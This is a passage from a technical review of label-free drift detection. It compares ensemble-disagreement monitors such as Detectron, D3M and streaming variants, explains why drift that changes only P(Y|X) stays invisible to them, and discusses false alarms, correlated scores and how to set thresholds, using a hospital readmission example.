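The comparison on the heart data isn't entirely even. Detectron and CTST used boosted trees, while the other methods, including the ensembles, used small neural networks. The networks were about as accurate as the trees on familiar patients, but their AUC on new patients was 0.42, worse than chance. The ensembles should therefore have had a large change to detect, but they detected it poorly.

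Ginsberg and colleagues also compared Detectron with Projection Norm, a method for estimating a model's error without labels. Projection Norm detected the CIFAR-10.1 shift in 39% of trials with 50 images, and needed about 500 to detect it nearly every time. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) uses Detectron for samples smaller than 100 because it performs best at that size and needs little tuning.

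### What Detectron counts as harmful

Detectron defines a shift as harmful if several models that are all accurate on old data disagree with one another more often on new data. This definition doesn't include the deployed model's accuracy. It also doesn't cover real drift, because Detectron assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same.

The motivation is that models often work beyond the exact data they were trained on. Ginsberg and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees, and it was almost equally accurate at every tested angle from −5 to 85 degrees. A good monitor should therefore ignore a shift in the inputs from 40 to 50 degrees. Critics of the same type should also classify digits at the new angle correctly, which would make it hard for them to disagree there.

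This is plausible, but the digit experiment didn't include Detectron. All three shifts in the main comparison lowered performance, so the detection rates don't show how often the test would flag a harmless shift. The 5% false-alarm rate applies only when the new data come from the old distribution.

The result also depends on how flexible the models are. In an illustration by Ginsberg and colleagues, a curved line separates two classes of points. Straight-line classifiers that fit the training points cannot disagree elsewhere, so they miss even a distant shift. Classifiers with the right kind of curve can disagree about distant points but not nearby ones, while more flexible classifiers can disagree about both. A hospital that replaces a simple model with a large network may therefore get more alarms from the same change in its patients.

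An alarm can also cause social harm. Detectron quickly raised one when a model trained on photos of light-skinned celebrities received photos of people with darker skin. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that if such alarms stop a model from being used for some groups, those groups may get worse care. They recommend collecting more diverse training data instead of relying on the alarm.

### D3M's three stages

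Every Detectron test requires the training data and more training. Privacy rules may prevent a hospital from keeping its old records next to the deployed model, and a small device may not have the computing power. D3M, the 2025 method by Nguyen and colleagues, does all its training before deployment:

1. **Train.** The developer trains a neural network with a special last layer. For each patient, this layer gives a Gaussian distribution of possible scores instead of one fixed score per outcome. The deployed prediction is based on the average over many draws from it.
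2. **Calibrate.** D3M takes a sample of held-out old patients and makes 5,000 draws of predictions for them. It compares each draw with the deployed predictions and records the largest share of patients on whom any draw disagrees. It repeats this for 1,000 samples.
3. **Deploy.** D3M makes the same calculation for an equally large sample of new patients. It raises an alarm if the largest share is at or above a high percentile of the calibration results.

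D3M makes many draws and keeps the one that disagrees most, which replaces Detectron's step of training critics to disagree. D3M needs only the network and the stored calibration results, but the network must have the special layer from the start. A hospital that uses boosted trees could run Detectron on its existing model but would have to replace the model to use D3M.

Nguyen and colleagues found that varying only the last layer produced predictions that mostly agreed. To get more variety, D3M turns each drawn set of scores into probabilities and samples an outcome from them. If a patient has a 40% chance of returning, about 40% of the sampled outcomes will disagree with the deployed forecast, even if every draw of the last layer gives the same 40%. D3M's "disagreement" therefore includes ambiguity in the data and is closer to predictive entropy than to mutual information.

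D3M also makes the draws independently for each patient, so a single draw doesn't represent one coherent alternative model. If each of 50 patients has a 10% chance of a different prediction in any draw, the average number of disagreements per draw is 5, and the maximum across 5,000 draws is about 14. If the chance rises to 20%, the average becomes 10 and the maximum about 21. The maximum largely follows the average, which suggests that D3M works much like a monitor of a single network's total uncertainty.

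### What D3M's guarantees cover

Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees for an idealized D3M that can search all models with low error on old data and find the one that disagrees most. In the final version of the paper, they acknowledge that the real D3M also samples models outside this set. They report that it still works well, but the guarantees apply to it only approximately.

The idealized method, like Detectron, defines harm through disagreement. A shift is harmful if some model with low error on old data disagrees with the deployed model more often on new data than on old. If the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed, and some model in the class always predicts the true label, then every loss of accuracy meets this definition, because that model has no error on old data and disagrees with the deployed model whenever the deployed model is wrong.

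The reverse doesn't hold in general, because the critic may be the one that is wrong. An earlier version of the paper gives a condition under which disagreement does imply a loss of accuracy, but no actual shift can meet it. The condition requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs and ε is the deployed model's error on old data. Total variation distance is the largest possible change in the probability of any event, including disagreement between two models, so the probability of disagreement can't rise by more than κ.

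The idealized method can also miss shifts that are harmful by its own definition, because it compares only the largest disagreement on old data with the largest on new data. Suppose one critic disagrees on 12% of old patients and 5% of new ones, while another disagrees on 2% of old patients and 10% of new ones. The second critic's increase indicates a harmful shift, but the maximum falls from 12% to 10%, so D3M raises no alarm. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in such cases the detection rate is at most roughly the false-alarm rate, however much data there is. They recommend deploying a more accurate model, since fewer alternatives can then match it on old data.

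### D3M's detection rates

Nguyen and colleagues used the same three datasets as the Detectron experiments. The table gives D3M's average detection rate and standard deviation over ten complete runs, each with a newly trained network.

| Number of new inputs | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% ± 19 | 40% ± 10 | 89% ± 20 |
| 20 | 25% ± 28 | 45% ± 10 | 93% ± 5 |
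| 50 | 69% ± 33 | 74% ± 12 | 99% ± 2 |
| 100 | 93% ± 10 | 91% ± 11 | 100% ± 0 |
| 200 | 99% ± 1 | 99% ± 1 | 100% ± 0 |

The spread matters because a hospital deploys one network, not the average of ten. With 50 heart patients, a standard deviation of 33 points means that the detection rate for some networks was much lower than 69%. With 200 patients, or two days of discharges at the hospital, the problem almost disappears.

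Ginsberg and colleagues report margins of error of at most about 5 points for Detectron. These margins reflect the choice of new inputs over 100 trials and don't include the variation from training a new deployed model.

The two methods' detection rates aren't directly comparable either. Nguyen and colleagues say they set the false-alarm rate to 10% in all experiments, but the captions for their hospital results give 5%. Their figures for the competing methods are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 5%. If D3M did use 10%, it had an advantage. For a normally distributed score, a test that detects a shift half the time at a 5% false-alarm rate would detect it 64% of the time at 10%.

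The D3M paper lists results for only the disagreement version of Detectron. With ten heart patients, D3M detected the shift in 38% of trials and that version in 24%, but Detectron's entropy version detected it in 45%. With 20 patients, D3M detected the shift in 25% of trials and the entropy version in 88%.

Two choices in the experiments also favored D3M. Nguyen and colleagues searched for settings that gave few false alarms and the highest detection rate, which requires examples of the harmful shift. They then counted only runs in which false alarms on held-out old data stayed below 10%, and kept training networks until they had ten such runs. A hospital could apply the same 10% limit, which requires only old data, but it couldn't choose settings this way because it wouldn't have examples of a future shift.

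### D3M on hospital records

Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on records from GEMINI, a Canadian research database of general medicine inpatients. The data cover more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, with 900 features per patient. The model predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days, and D3M examined samples of 200 patients.

They trained the model on patients from before 2018 and then ran it on each following half-year, up to the end of 2021. Its performance hardly changed, even after the COVID-19 pandemic began. D3M raised fewer alarms than the competing methods. Of the evidence in this section, this comes closest to what the hospital needs, since the patients changed over several years and the monitor still raised few alarms.

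A monitor that never raises an alarm would pass this test, so they also created a harmful shift. They trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, 0.8% of whom died within 14 days, and replaced a growing share of the test patients with people over 85, 7.8% of whom died in that time. The model's performance fell clearly as the share rose. D3M detected the shift, but so did all the other methods. The change was so extreme that we can infer little from this result about how D3M would handle a moderate one, such as the opening of a geriatric ward at a hospital that already treats many older patients.

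### Flipping labels in a streaming ensemble

Detectron and D3M both test one sample of new data against a fixed set of old data. Sá Neves and colleagues adapted the idea to ensembles that keep learning from a stream. They divide each incoming batch into two consecutive windows and make a copy of the ensemble for each. They train each copy on the inputs in its window, using the ensemble's own predictions, flipped, as the labels. If one window's data are easier to disagree about, the two copies should end up with different amounts of disagreement among their members.

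A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the two copies' pairwise vote disagreement rates, and a significant difference counts as a drift. The method compares only neighboring windows, so, like KSWIN, it may miss a drift too slow to make them differ much.

Sá Neves and colleagues used ensembles of 100 members and synthetic streams of 90,000 inputs with five drifts each. The table summarizes their results for ten streams, each in an abrupt and a gradual version. Delays are averages, measured in inputs, and false alarms are totals over the ten streams.

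| Method | Delay, abrupt | False alarms, abrupt | Delay, gradual | False alarms, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, neural networks | 907 | 14 | 1,628 | 24 |
| Disagreement, incremental trees | 1,962 | 85 | 2,837 | 47 |
| ADWIN on errors | 895 | 25 | 3,619 | 12 |
| Page-Hinkley on errors | 596 | 30 | 2,267 | 19 |
| Input monitor (IBDD) | 95 | 841 | 210 | 331 |

With neural networks, the method detected abrupt drifts about as fast as ADWIN and raised fewer false alarms, although ADWIN had access to the model's errors. It detected gradual drifts faster than both error monitors but raised more false alarms. With trees, it took about twice as long as with neural networks to detect abrupt drifts and raised 85 false alarms, more than the 50 drifts it was supposed to find. The input monitor was very fast, but it raised so many alarms that some probably came soon after a drift by chance.

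The scoring was lenient for every method. An alarm counted as a detection if it came within 7,500 inputs of an abrupt drift, and the drifts were about 15,000 inputs apart, so an alarm at a random moment had roughly an even chance of counting as a detection. The delays also exclude drifts that a method missed.

The method also needs some labels, because it uses the ensemble's current error to decide how intensively to train. In the experiments the labels were available immediately, but the hospital would have to use an error rate that is 30 days old.

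### Why incremental trees did worse

Sá Neves and colleagues blame the rigidity of incremental trees. A neural network adjusts many weights after each batch, so training on flipped labels can quickly change its predictions for the new inputs. An incremental tree adds a branch only when there is enough evidence that the split is useful. A short period of training on flipped labels therefore leaves most of the tree unchanged, and the amount of disagreement depends more on the tree's history than on the new data.

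Detectron's results support this explanation. Detectron did well on the heart data with boosted trees, so trees themselves don't seem to be the problem. It fits its trees to the old and new records together, so the new records can influence where the trees split. The hospital could do the same with a model it retrains from time to time. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, and Sá Neves and colleagues didn't test trees whose existing splits could change. They suggest trying methods that reorganize a tree from its individual rules.

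### 4,950 pairs from 100 models

The streaming method's Kolmogorov-Smirnov test wrongly treats the disagreement rates between pairs of ensemble members as independent observations, whether the members are networks or trees. An ensemble of 100 members has 4,950 pairs, and each member belongs to 99 of them. If one member changes its predictions, 99 of the rates can change with it.

All the rates in a window also come from the same inputs. If the second window happens to contain a few more ambiguous patients than the first, nearly all the pairs may disagree more often, even without drift.

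Treating the pairs as independent makes the test far too sensitive. At a significance level of 5%, two samples of 4,950 independent values differ significantly if their Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is above about 0.03. With 100 independent values in each sample, the threshold would be about 0.19. The number of independent observations is hard to determine but certainly much smaller than 4,950.

This may have caused some of the false alarms, though it doesn't explain why the trees had so many more than the networks. Sá Neves and colleagues tuned each method's settings, which may have partly compensated for it. A more direct solution is to set the threshold with calibration runs, as Detectron does. The hospital could compute the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance for many pairs of neighboring windows from a period without known drift, and raise an alarm only when a new distance exceeds the 95th percentile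 of those distances. The pairs would still depend on one another, but in the same way in the calibration data and the new data, so the threshold would account for this.

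## Drift that leaves disagreement unchanged

A better threshold reduces false alarms, but it can't help detect drift that leaves disagreement unchanged. Neither can adding ensemble members or changing the detector. The nurses' home visits cause this kind of drift because they change the outcomes but not the records.

### Why real drift can be invisible

The argument has three premises:

1. The members are frozen, so each one always gives the same record the same prediction.
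2. The monitor computes the disagreement score from those predictions alone, so the score is a function of the record, d(x).
3. The drift changes P(Y|X) but not P(X).

Take any value t. The share of patients with a score of at most t is

P(d(X) ≤ t) = P(X ∈ A), where A = {x : d(x) ≤ t}.

Because the members are frozen, A is a fixed set of records, and its probability depends only on P(X). The share is therefore the same before and after the drift. This holds for every t, so the distribution of scores stays the same however much P(Y|X) changes.

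If patients arrive independently, ADWIN and KSWIN raise alarms after the drift only as often as they would have raised false alarms without it. Dropout adds randomness to the scores, but this randomness doesn't depend on the outcomes. Detectron's critics train on the new patients' records without their outcomes, so the argument also applies to them.

Suppose the nurses visit only high-risk patients:

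| Patients | Share | Forecast | Disagreement | Return rate before | Return rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 80% | Won't return | 0.02 | 5% | 5% |
| High risk | 20% | Will return | 0.32 | 80% | 40% |

Average disagreement is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.08 in both periods. The error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8% before the visits and 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16% after. Reversing every patient's outcome would raise the original error rate from 8% to 92%, but average disagreement would still be 0.08.

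*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) states the general rule that, without labels, a monitor can detect only drifts that change P(X), whether or not P(Y|X) also changes.

### Flipped outcomes in loan data

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, studied 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club. A logistic regression trained on loans from 2008 predicted defaults in each of the next ten years, and four label-free measures tracked changes in the model's inputs, scores, entropy and confidence. Solozobov then reversed the recorded outcomes of 3% of the loans in 2009, rising to 25% from 2013 onward. The reversals changed none of the four measures in any year.

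The result was guaranteed, because none of the measures uses the outcomes. Solozobov calls it a "structural verification", and it mainly shows that no labels had leaked into the monitoring software. The study had only one model, so it didn't measure disagreement, but the same argument applies because disagreement doesn't use the outcomes either.

Borrowers had changed so much since 2008 that the system rated the drift "critical" every year from 2011, whether or not a quarter of the outcomes were reversed. A lender therefore couldn't have detected the reversal from the alarm level.

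Solozobov still considers disagreement between models the most promising way to detect attacks that leave the input distribution unchanged. With frozen models, this can work only if the input distribution merely looks unchanged. For example, an attacker might change P(X) by altering which feature values occur together while keeping each feature's own distribution the same. A monitor that checks one feature at a time would miss this, but the models might disagree more.

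The paper also describes disagreement as missing drift only when all models degrade identically, which is too narrow. Suppose two models are each right about 90% of patients and disagree on 20%. After a real drift, one might be right about 70% and the other about 85%, while they still disagree on the same patients.

### What the Lukats benchmark tested

In *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) say that detectors without labels can't find real drift unless the inputs change too. Solozobov cites them as having confirmed this by experiment, but they infer it from the detectors' design. They couldn't have tested it on their 11 real data streams, because nobody knows what kind of drift many of them contain or when it occurs. All seven detectors in the benchmark monitor the inputs directly, and none uses disagreement.

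Lukats and colleagues also note that many synthetic streams create drift only by changing the rule that produces the labels. Such streams are useless for testing a label-free detector, so the researchers built two new ones in which the inputs also change.

The benchmark shows that detectors can miss drifts that change the inputs. On the insect stream with five abrupt temperature changes, the detector D3 had the best combined score for false alarms, delay and missed drifts, but it missed three of the five changes. It ranked first because it detected the other two quickly and raised a false alarm only about once every 20,700 inputs. Two other detectors found all five changes but raised false alarms about once every 4,900 and 2,300 inputs.

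### Conformal blindness

*Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) describes a monitor that misses an enormous shift even though it has access to the labels. For each case, the monitor scores how typical the label is for the input and ranks that score among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, the ranks are spread evenly. The monitor bets against an even spread, and a large gain is evidence of a change.

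In the example, X and Y are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The score is the probability density of Y given X. After 10,000 cases, the average of (X, Y) jumps from (0, 0) to (20, 10). The old and new cases form two separate clusters, yet the monitor's capital does not grow. If the average instead jumps only to (2, 2), the capital grows to more than 10²⁵⁵ times its starting value.

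The difference lies in the relation between X and Y. At first, the expected value of Y for a given x is 0.5x. After the jump to (20, 10) it is

10 + 0.5 · (x − 20) = 0.5x,

the same as before. The score depends only on how far Y is from this expected value, so its distribution hasn't changed. After the jump to (2, 2), the expected value is 0.5x + 1, so the old predictions are too low by 1 on average.

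The monitor therefore missed a covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes but their relation to the labels does not. Solozobov uses this example to illustrate conformal blindness, but describes conformal blindness as the opposite case, where only that relation changes. The predictions in the example are as good as they were before the shift, so a hospital would be glad to have a monitor that ignored it.

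The same mechanism can hide harmful shifts, because a monitor that follows one score can't detect a change that preserves that score's distribution. In *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) demonstrates this with a score that needs no labels, the highest probability that a digit classifier gives to any digit. Hallberg Szabadváry replaced each digit image with a letter image chosen at random from the five whose scores were closest to its own. The monitor didn't react, although every image was now a letter and the classifier could only answer with digits. It quickly detected letters that hadn't been matched by score. A natural shift is unlikely to match the old scores so closely, but an attacker who knows the score could try to.

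The paper also divides the size of a shift into a visible part and a hidden part. It measures size by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

total shift = shift in the scores + average shift among cases with the same score.

Only the first part can affect the monitor. Suppose the hospital's disagreement scores have the same distribution for older and younger patients. The geriatric ward raises the share of patients over 75 from 30% to 60%, and nothing else changes. The total shift is

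0.3 · log₂(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 · log₂(0.7/0.4) ≈ 0.27 bits,

and all of it is hidden, even though the same shift made the model less accurate in the earlier example.

A second score can detect drift that the first one misses. In the example with the normal distributions, Hallberg Szabadváry detected the jump to (20, 10) by adding a score for how far each case is from the old average. This is a reason for the hospital to monitor the inputs as well as the disagreement, though a second score will also miss some kinds of drift.

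### Mistakes that all members share

Monitoring disagreement can fail to detect drift in the geriatric ward only if the ensemble members agree about older patients as often as about younger ones, even though they are wrong about older patients more often. This can happen when all the members have learned the same mistake.

Suppose the hospital starts to admit patients from a neighboring region, whose earlier admissions are stored in another computer system. Their records show no earlier admissions, and every member has learned that patients with such records rarely return. The new patients make up 10% of discharges. Members disagree on only 1% of them, but the forecasts are wrong for 30%. For everyone else, disagreement and error both stay at 8%. Average disagreement falls from 8% to 7.3%, while the error rate rises from 8% to 10.2%.

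A monitor that reacts only to rising disagreement would never raise an alarm here. ADWIN could eventually detect the fall in disagreement, but the staff might then conclude that the patients had become easier to predict. The calibration condition fails most badly in this situation.

Training the members with different random seeds offers little protection, because they all learn the misleading pattern from the same records. Giving them different features should help more, since a member that never sees earlier admissions can't be misled by them. But this can fail if the drift affects all the features together, as in Sethi and Kantardzic's test with one tree per feature.

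### Agreement far from the training data

Members can also agree more as patients become less familiar. Suppose a single number x summarizes each record, and two members give the probabilities sigmoid(x) and sigmoid(2x), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The boundary between the two forecasts is at x = 0 for both members, but the second member's probability approaches 0 or 1 faster as x moves away from 0.

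| x | sigmoid(x) | sigmoid(2x) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.998 | 0.045 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.002 |

If training patients mostly had values between −1 and 1, a patient with a value of 6 is unlike any of them, yet the ensemble members agree almost perfectly. A change of units could cause this. Creatinine, a measure of kidney function, is about 88 times larger in micromoles per liter than in milligrams per deciliter, so every member would classify a healthy patient as extremely ill. An input monitor would detect this error immediately.

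Disagreement among neural networks often stops changing as inputs drift far from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) shows that ReLU networks, a very common type, can become arbitrarily confident on such inputs. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the analysis to ensembles. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes its output scores with a linear formula in each. If one feature keeps growing, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the scores grow without limit and the probabilities settle at fixed values. Once every member's probabilities have settled, the ensemble's variance, predictive entropy and mutual information are fixed too.

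The fixed level of disagreement can be high or low. If one member's probability goes to 1 and another's goes to 0, they will disagree however extreme the input becomes. But two members that have both learned that a high value means a high risk will agree. A monitor for unfamiliar patients would need disagreement to increase for more distant patients, but it doesn't in either case.

The theorem requires every output score of every member to depend on every feature in the outermost region. It also requires the growing feature to be a continuous number, which rules out categories such as diagnoses. In their plots of a simple two-class problem, Ulmer and Cinà found exceptions along decision boundaries and fewer flat regions in an ensemble trained to have diverse members. They mention an earlier study in which such uncertainty methods failed to identify clinically relevant groups of unfamiliar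 patients. Decision trees have a simpler version of the problem, because a tree gives the same prediction for every value beyond its last split.

The loan data contain a possible example, though with a single model. In one test, Solozobov added random noise to three features, including income. For the 2013 loans, the noise had twice the spread of the features, but the model's entropy fell from 0.765 to 0.736. The noise probably pushed many loans away from the decision boundary, into regions where the model is more confident.

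### A small group in a large average

A drift may affect only a few patients. Suppose the disagreement score averages 0.05, and a new treatment on one ward changes the records of its patients, who make up 2% of discharges. Their average score rises to 0.6. The overall average becomes

0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.061.

If the scores within each group have a variance of 0.01 and ADWIN's window holds 5,000 older scores, ADWIN with its variance-based threshold would typically need about 8,000 new patients to detect this rise. That would take 80 days at 100 discharges a day, and by then the hospital would know the outcomes of patients discharged in the first 50 days. KSWIN would do no better, because the distance between the old and new distributions is at most 0.02.

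If ADWIN received only that ward's scores, with 100 older ones in its window, it would need about 22 new patients, or 11 days, to detect the change. The hospital could run a separate detector for each ward, but it would have to guess which groups matter, and each additional detector can raise false alarms. The affected patients may also be spread across wards and share only a combination of features that nobody thought to track.

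The harm can be just as hard to see in the overall error rate. If the error rate of this ward's forecasts rose from 8% to 58%, the hospital's overall error rate would rise by only one percentage point.

### How often the inputs change too

The usual reply to the impossibility argument is that P(Y|X) rarely changes alone. New treatments, new equipment and economic crises tend to alter the inputs as well, so a label-free monitor may still react. In the Lending Club data, the default rate rose from 13% in 2009 to 27% in 2017, and the inputs also changed a great deal. This is consistent with the reply but doesn't establish how much of the increase was real drift.

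Even the home visits would eventually affect the records. In the example, the overall return rate falls from 20% to 12%. Some discharged patients have just returned to the hospital, so the share of records with a very recent admission would fall too. But those returns are the labels the hospital was waiting for, so this change in the inputs gives no earlier warning than the outcomes do.

Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) object in *Time to Retrain?* that there is "no guarantee" that the inputs will change. In their example, a model at the telecommunications company Ericsson used router data from hundreds of sites to predict network congestion an hour ahead. Equipment upgrades changed the relation between the data and congestion twice within one month, but Pham and colleagues report that the distribution of the inputs stayed the same.

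Their method, CDSeer, detected both changes by measuring disagreement, but one of its two models wasn't frozen. CDSeer groups the latest 1,000 inputs into clusters and asks an expert to label one input from each. It extends these labels to similar inputs and uses them to retrain a second model, the "inspector". It then applies the Page-Hinkley test to the disagreement between the inspector and the deployed model. Because the inspector learns from new labels, a change in P(Y|X) can change its predictions, so the first premise of the impossibility argument doesn't hold.

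CDSeer found both drifts in all five runs using labels for only 0.6% of the data, and 71% of its alarms were correct. An error monitor that used all the labels raised no false alarms but found only one of the two drifts. Two drifts are too few for a reliable comparison, but the result shows that a small number of recent labels can make disagreement sensitive to real drift. The hospital could train an inspector too, but only on outcomes that are a month old.

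We can't tell from one case in a router network how common such drifts are. Nobody seems to have counted them, and doing so would be hard because, as Cerqueira and colleagues point out, the times of drifts in real data are typically unknown. A count would also need enough labels from before and after each drift to separate a change in P(Y|X) from a change in P(X). The claim that the inputs usually change too is plausible but remains an assumption.

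Even when P(X) and P(Y|X) both change, the size of the alarm does not reflect the change in P(Y|X). Solozobov ran the test with noisy features twice, once with the original outcomes and once with up to 20% of them reversed. All four measures were identical in the two runs.

### Advice in a tool's documentation

*Uncertainty-Based Drift Detection*, a documentation page for the DataEval software library, recommends monitoring a classifier's entropy when labels are late or unavailable. It lists "concept drift (P(Y|X) changes)" as a reason to use the method. It also says that input monitors can miss a change in the relation between inputs and outputs when the inputs appear stable, which implies that an entropy monitor would do better.

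This advice is wrong for real drift alone, as the home visits show. They double the error rate without changing the distribution of the classifier's entropy. Entropy can do better than the page's univariate input monitor when only the combination of features changes, but that is still a change in P(X).

DataEval warns that the method may miss drift if the model stays confident when it is wrong, but the method can also miss drift when the model is uncertain. In the hospital example, the members are far from unanimous about high-risk patients, and the monitor still misses the drift because it responds only to changes in uncertainty. The page also describes an alarm only for a significant rise in entropy, so drift that makes the model more confident wouldn't trigger it.

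The page credits the idea to Sethi and Kantardzic. MD3 checks against new labels only after an alarm, so that check wouldn't help when drift leaves disagreement unchanged.

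## Telling drift from noise and from harmless change

The nurses' home visits double the error rate without changing disagreement. Disagreement can also change while the model stays as accurate as before, because of chance, a faulty instrument or an ordinary winter. Every alarm that follows takes up staff time, and Singh (2026) warns in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* that engineers who get too many false alarms begin to ignore them or switch them off.

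### Chance variation in small batches

Suppose that two ensemble members disagree on 10% of patients in the long run, and the hospital calculates their disagreement rate for every 50 patients. The standard error of that rate is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 50) ≈ 0.042.

About one batch in eight will show disagreement on 16% of patients or more, even though nothing has changed.

Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records, drawing each day's batch at random from the same data, so that every alarm was false. One of the monitors was the population stability index (PSI), which is widely used in credit scoring. It divides a feature's values into bins and adds up

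(new share − old share) · ln(new share / old share)

over all the bins. With 50 records a day, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 it did so on an average of 12.2 days, and with 200 on 1.6. Random variation alone explains much of this. With ten bins and a large reference sample, the expected PSI of n unchanged records is about 9/n. That is 0.18 for 50 records, just below the usual alarm threshold of 0.2. A hospital that applied PSI to its daily disagreement scores would have the same problem.

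### Repeated tests

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time, so 1,000 tests produce about 50. A hospital that runs one independent test a day is more likely than not to have a false alarm within two weeks.

In *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, Heinrichs (2023) simulated a model whose quality stayed constant over 200 noisy measurements. A t-test on a sliding window of 40 measurements, repeated at each step without correction, raised a false alarm in about 80% of runs.

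The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which for 365 daily tests would lower the significance level from 5% to about 0.014%. The hospital would then miss more small drifts. Singh concludes that the correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed results show identical counts with and without it, so the experiment doesn't support that conclusion.

With sliding windows, the average number of false alarms is still 50 in 1,000 tests, but as with KSWIN, they come in clusters separated by long quiet periods. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2023) reports simulations in which the rate of false detections was orders of magnitude lower than the single-test threshold implied. The detector was therefore much less sensitive than its users had asked for, and they had no way of knowing by how much.

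### Correlated scores

Patients who leave the hospital on the same day may share a ward, a virus or a badly calibrated instrument, so their disagreement scores can resemble one another. Suppose each score depends on the one before it, with a correlation of 0.5. In the simplest such model, a first-order process, the correlation is 0.25 for scores two places apart, 0.125 for three, and so on. The number of independent scores that would give an equally precise average is

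n · (1 − 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = n/3.

An average over 1,000 patients is then only as precise as one over 333 independent patients. If the hospital ignores the correlation, it underestimates the standard error by a factor of √3, and a test designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a 26% rate instead.

Heinrichs allows for this by replacing the ordinary variance with the long-run variance, which also includes the covariances between scores at every distance. For the process above, the long-run variance is three times the ordinary variance. The hospital can estimate it by comparing the sums of neighboring blocks of scores instead of individual scores.

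### Faulty sensors, seasons and sampled predictions

Suppose a laboratory analyzer starts to give erratic values for a fifth of the hospital's patients, and the ensemble's average disagreement on those patients rises from 0.10 to 0.50. The average over all patients rises to 0.18 until someone repairs the analyzer. *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* tests detectors on prediction errors and finds that a smaller share of their alarms are correct as outliers become more common. It attributes this partly to ADWIN and KSWIN treating all deviations alike, and proposes handling outliers and drift separately.

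The score changes regularly with the seasons. The hospital's training data may cover a whole year, while the latest batch covers one week in January. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) gives the example of a camera system trained on images from day and night. Every nighttime batch differs from the full training data, so an ordinary test would raise alarms all night. Making the test less sensitive would stop the alarms but also hide changes the owner wants to know about.

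Dropout adds its own randomness. If a patient's passes predict "will return" half the time in the long run, the share in any 50 passes has a standard error of 0.07. Averaging over 100 patients reduces this to about 0.007, but the randomness can still affect detectors that compare individual scores. The hospital can avoid it by switching off the same 50 sets of neurons for every patient, which turns the passes into 50 fixed ensemble members.

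### Why the score alone may not be enough

People usually call a disturbance noise if it passes quickly and drift if it lasts. Khan and Sadaoui require the new concept to remain stable for some time. But when a change starts, we can't see how long it will last. Suppose the erratic values began on Monday. They may come from a broken analyzer that the laboratory will repair on Wednesday, or from a new model of analyzer that it plans to keep. On Tuesday the disagreement scores are the same in both cases, so no detector that uses only the scores can distinguish them. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) calls this ambiguity inherent wherever anomalies and drift occur together.

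A hospital can use recurrence to tell seasonal change from drift only after it has seen the pattern before. If ensemble disagreement rises every January, the rise looks like drift that began that month in the first year, though by the third year it looks seasonal.

Even a lasting change may be harmless. If the hospital starts to treat more patients whose records are unusual but whose outcomes are easy to predict, the members may disagree more while accuracy stays the same. A burst of noise, however, can do harm, since the broken analyzer may cause wrong forecasts for two days. The hospital would want that alarm, although retraining the model would be the wrong response. The hospital most needs to know whether errors have increased, and it can't tell from the score without an assumption about how disagreement and error are related.

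### Longer windows, persistence and better thresholds

The simplest remedy is to average over more patients. Increasing the batch from 50 to 200 halves the standard error, from 0.042 to 0.021, but at 100 discharges a day the larger batch takes two days to collect instead of half a day. Each further halving requires four times as many patients. If the scores are correlated as in the example above, 200 patients give a standard error of 0.037, only slightly better than 50 independent patients.

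The hospital could instead require the score to exceed its threshold on three days in a row. If each day has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the days are independent, three in a row will happen by chance about once every 23 years. But if a moderate drift pushes the score over the threshold on only 60% of days, requiring three in a row instead of one increases the average time to an alarm from 1.7 days to 9.1. The rule also doesn't prevent alarms caused by a flu season, which lasts for months. Some detectors partly compensate for the delay with a lower warning threshold, which Khan and Sadaoui describe as a signal to watch the data more closely.

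A third option is to set the threshold from the hospital's own normal data. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) describes a perfect detector as one with no false alarms and no delay, but every real threshold trades false alarms against delay. The hospital can measure this tradeoff by replaying the scores from a period without known problems at several thresholds, then pick one that would have caused, say, one false alarm a year. If it reshuffles the data to create more test periods, it should move whole weeks at a time, because shuffling individual patients would remove the correlation between neighboring scores.

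Cobb and Van Looveren argue that developers should use such reference data more, since statisticians working on change detection traditionally didn't have it. They add that if the monitor relies on the model, the reference records shouldn't be the ones used for training. Ensemble members usually agree more on records they were trained on, so thresholds based on those records would be too low. They also warn that with a single fixed threshold, the chance of a false alarm can vary a lot over time. Some methods adjust the threshold so that, if no alarm has occurred yet, the chance of a false one is the same at every step.

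A disagreement threshold works only if the reference period used to set it is typical. A threshold set during a mild winter will cause false alarms in a severe one, and a threshold set during a year with unnoticed drift may miss later drift.

### Testing for a change above a chosen size

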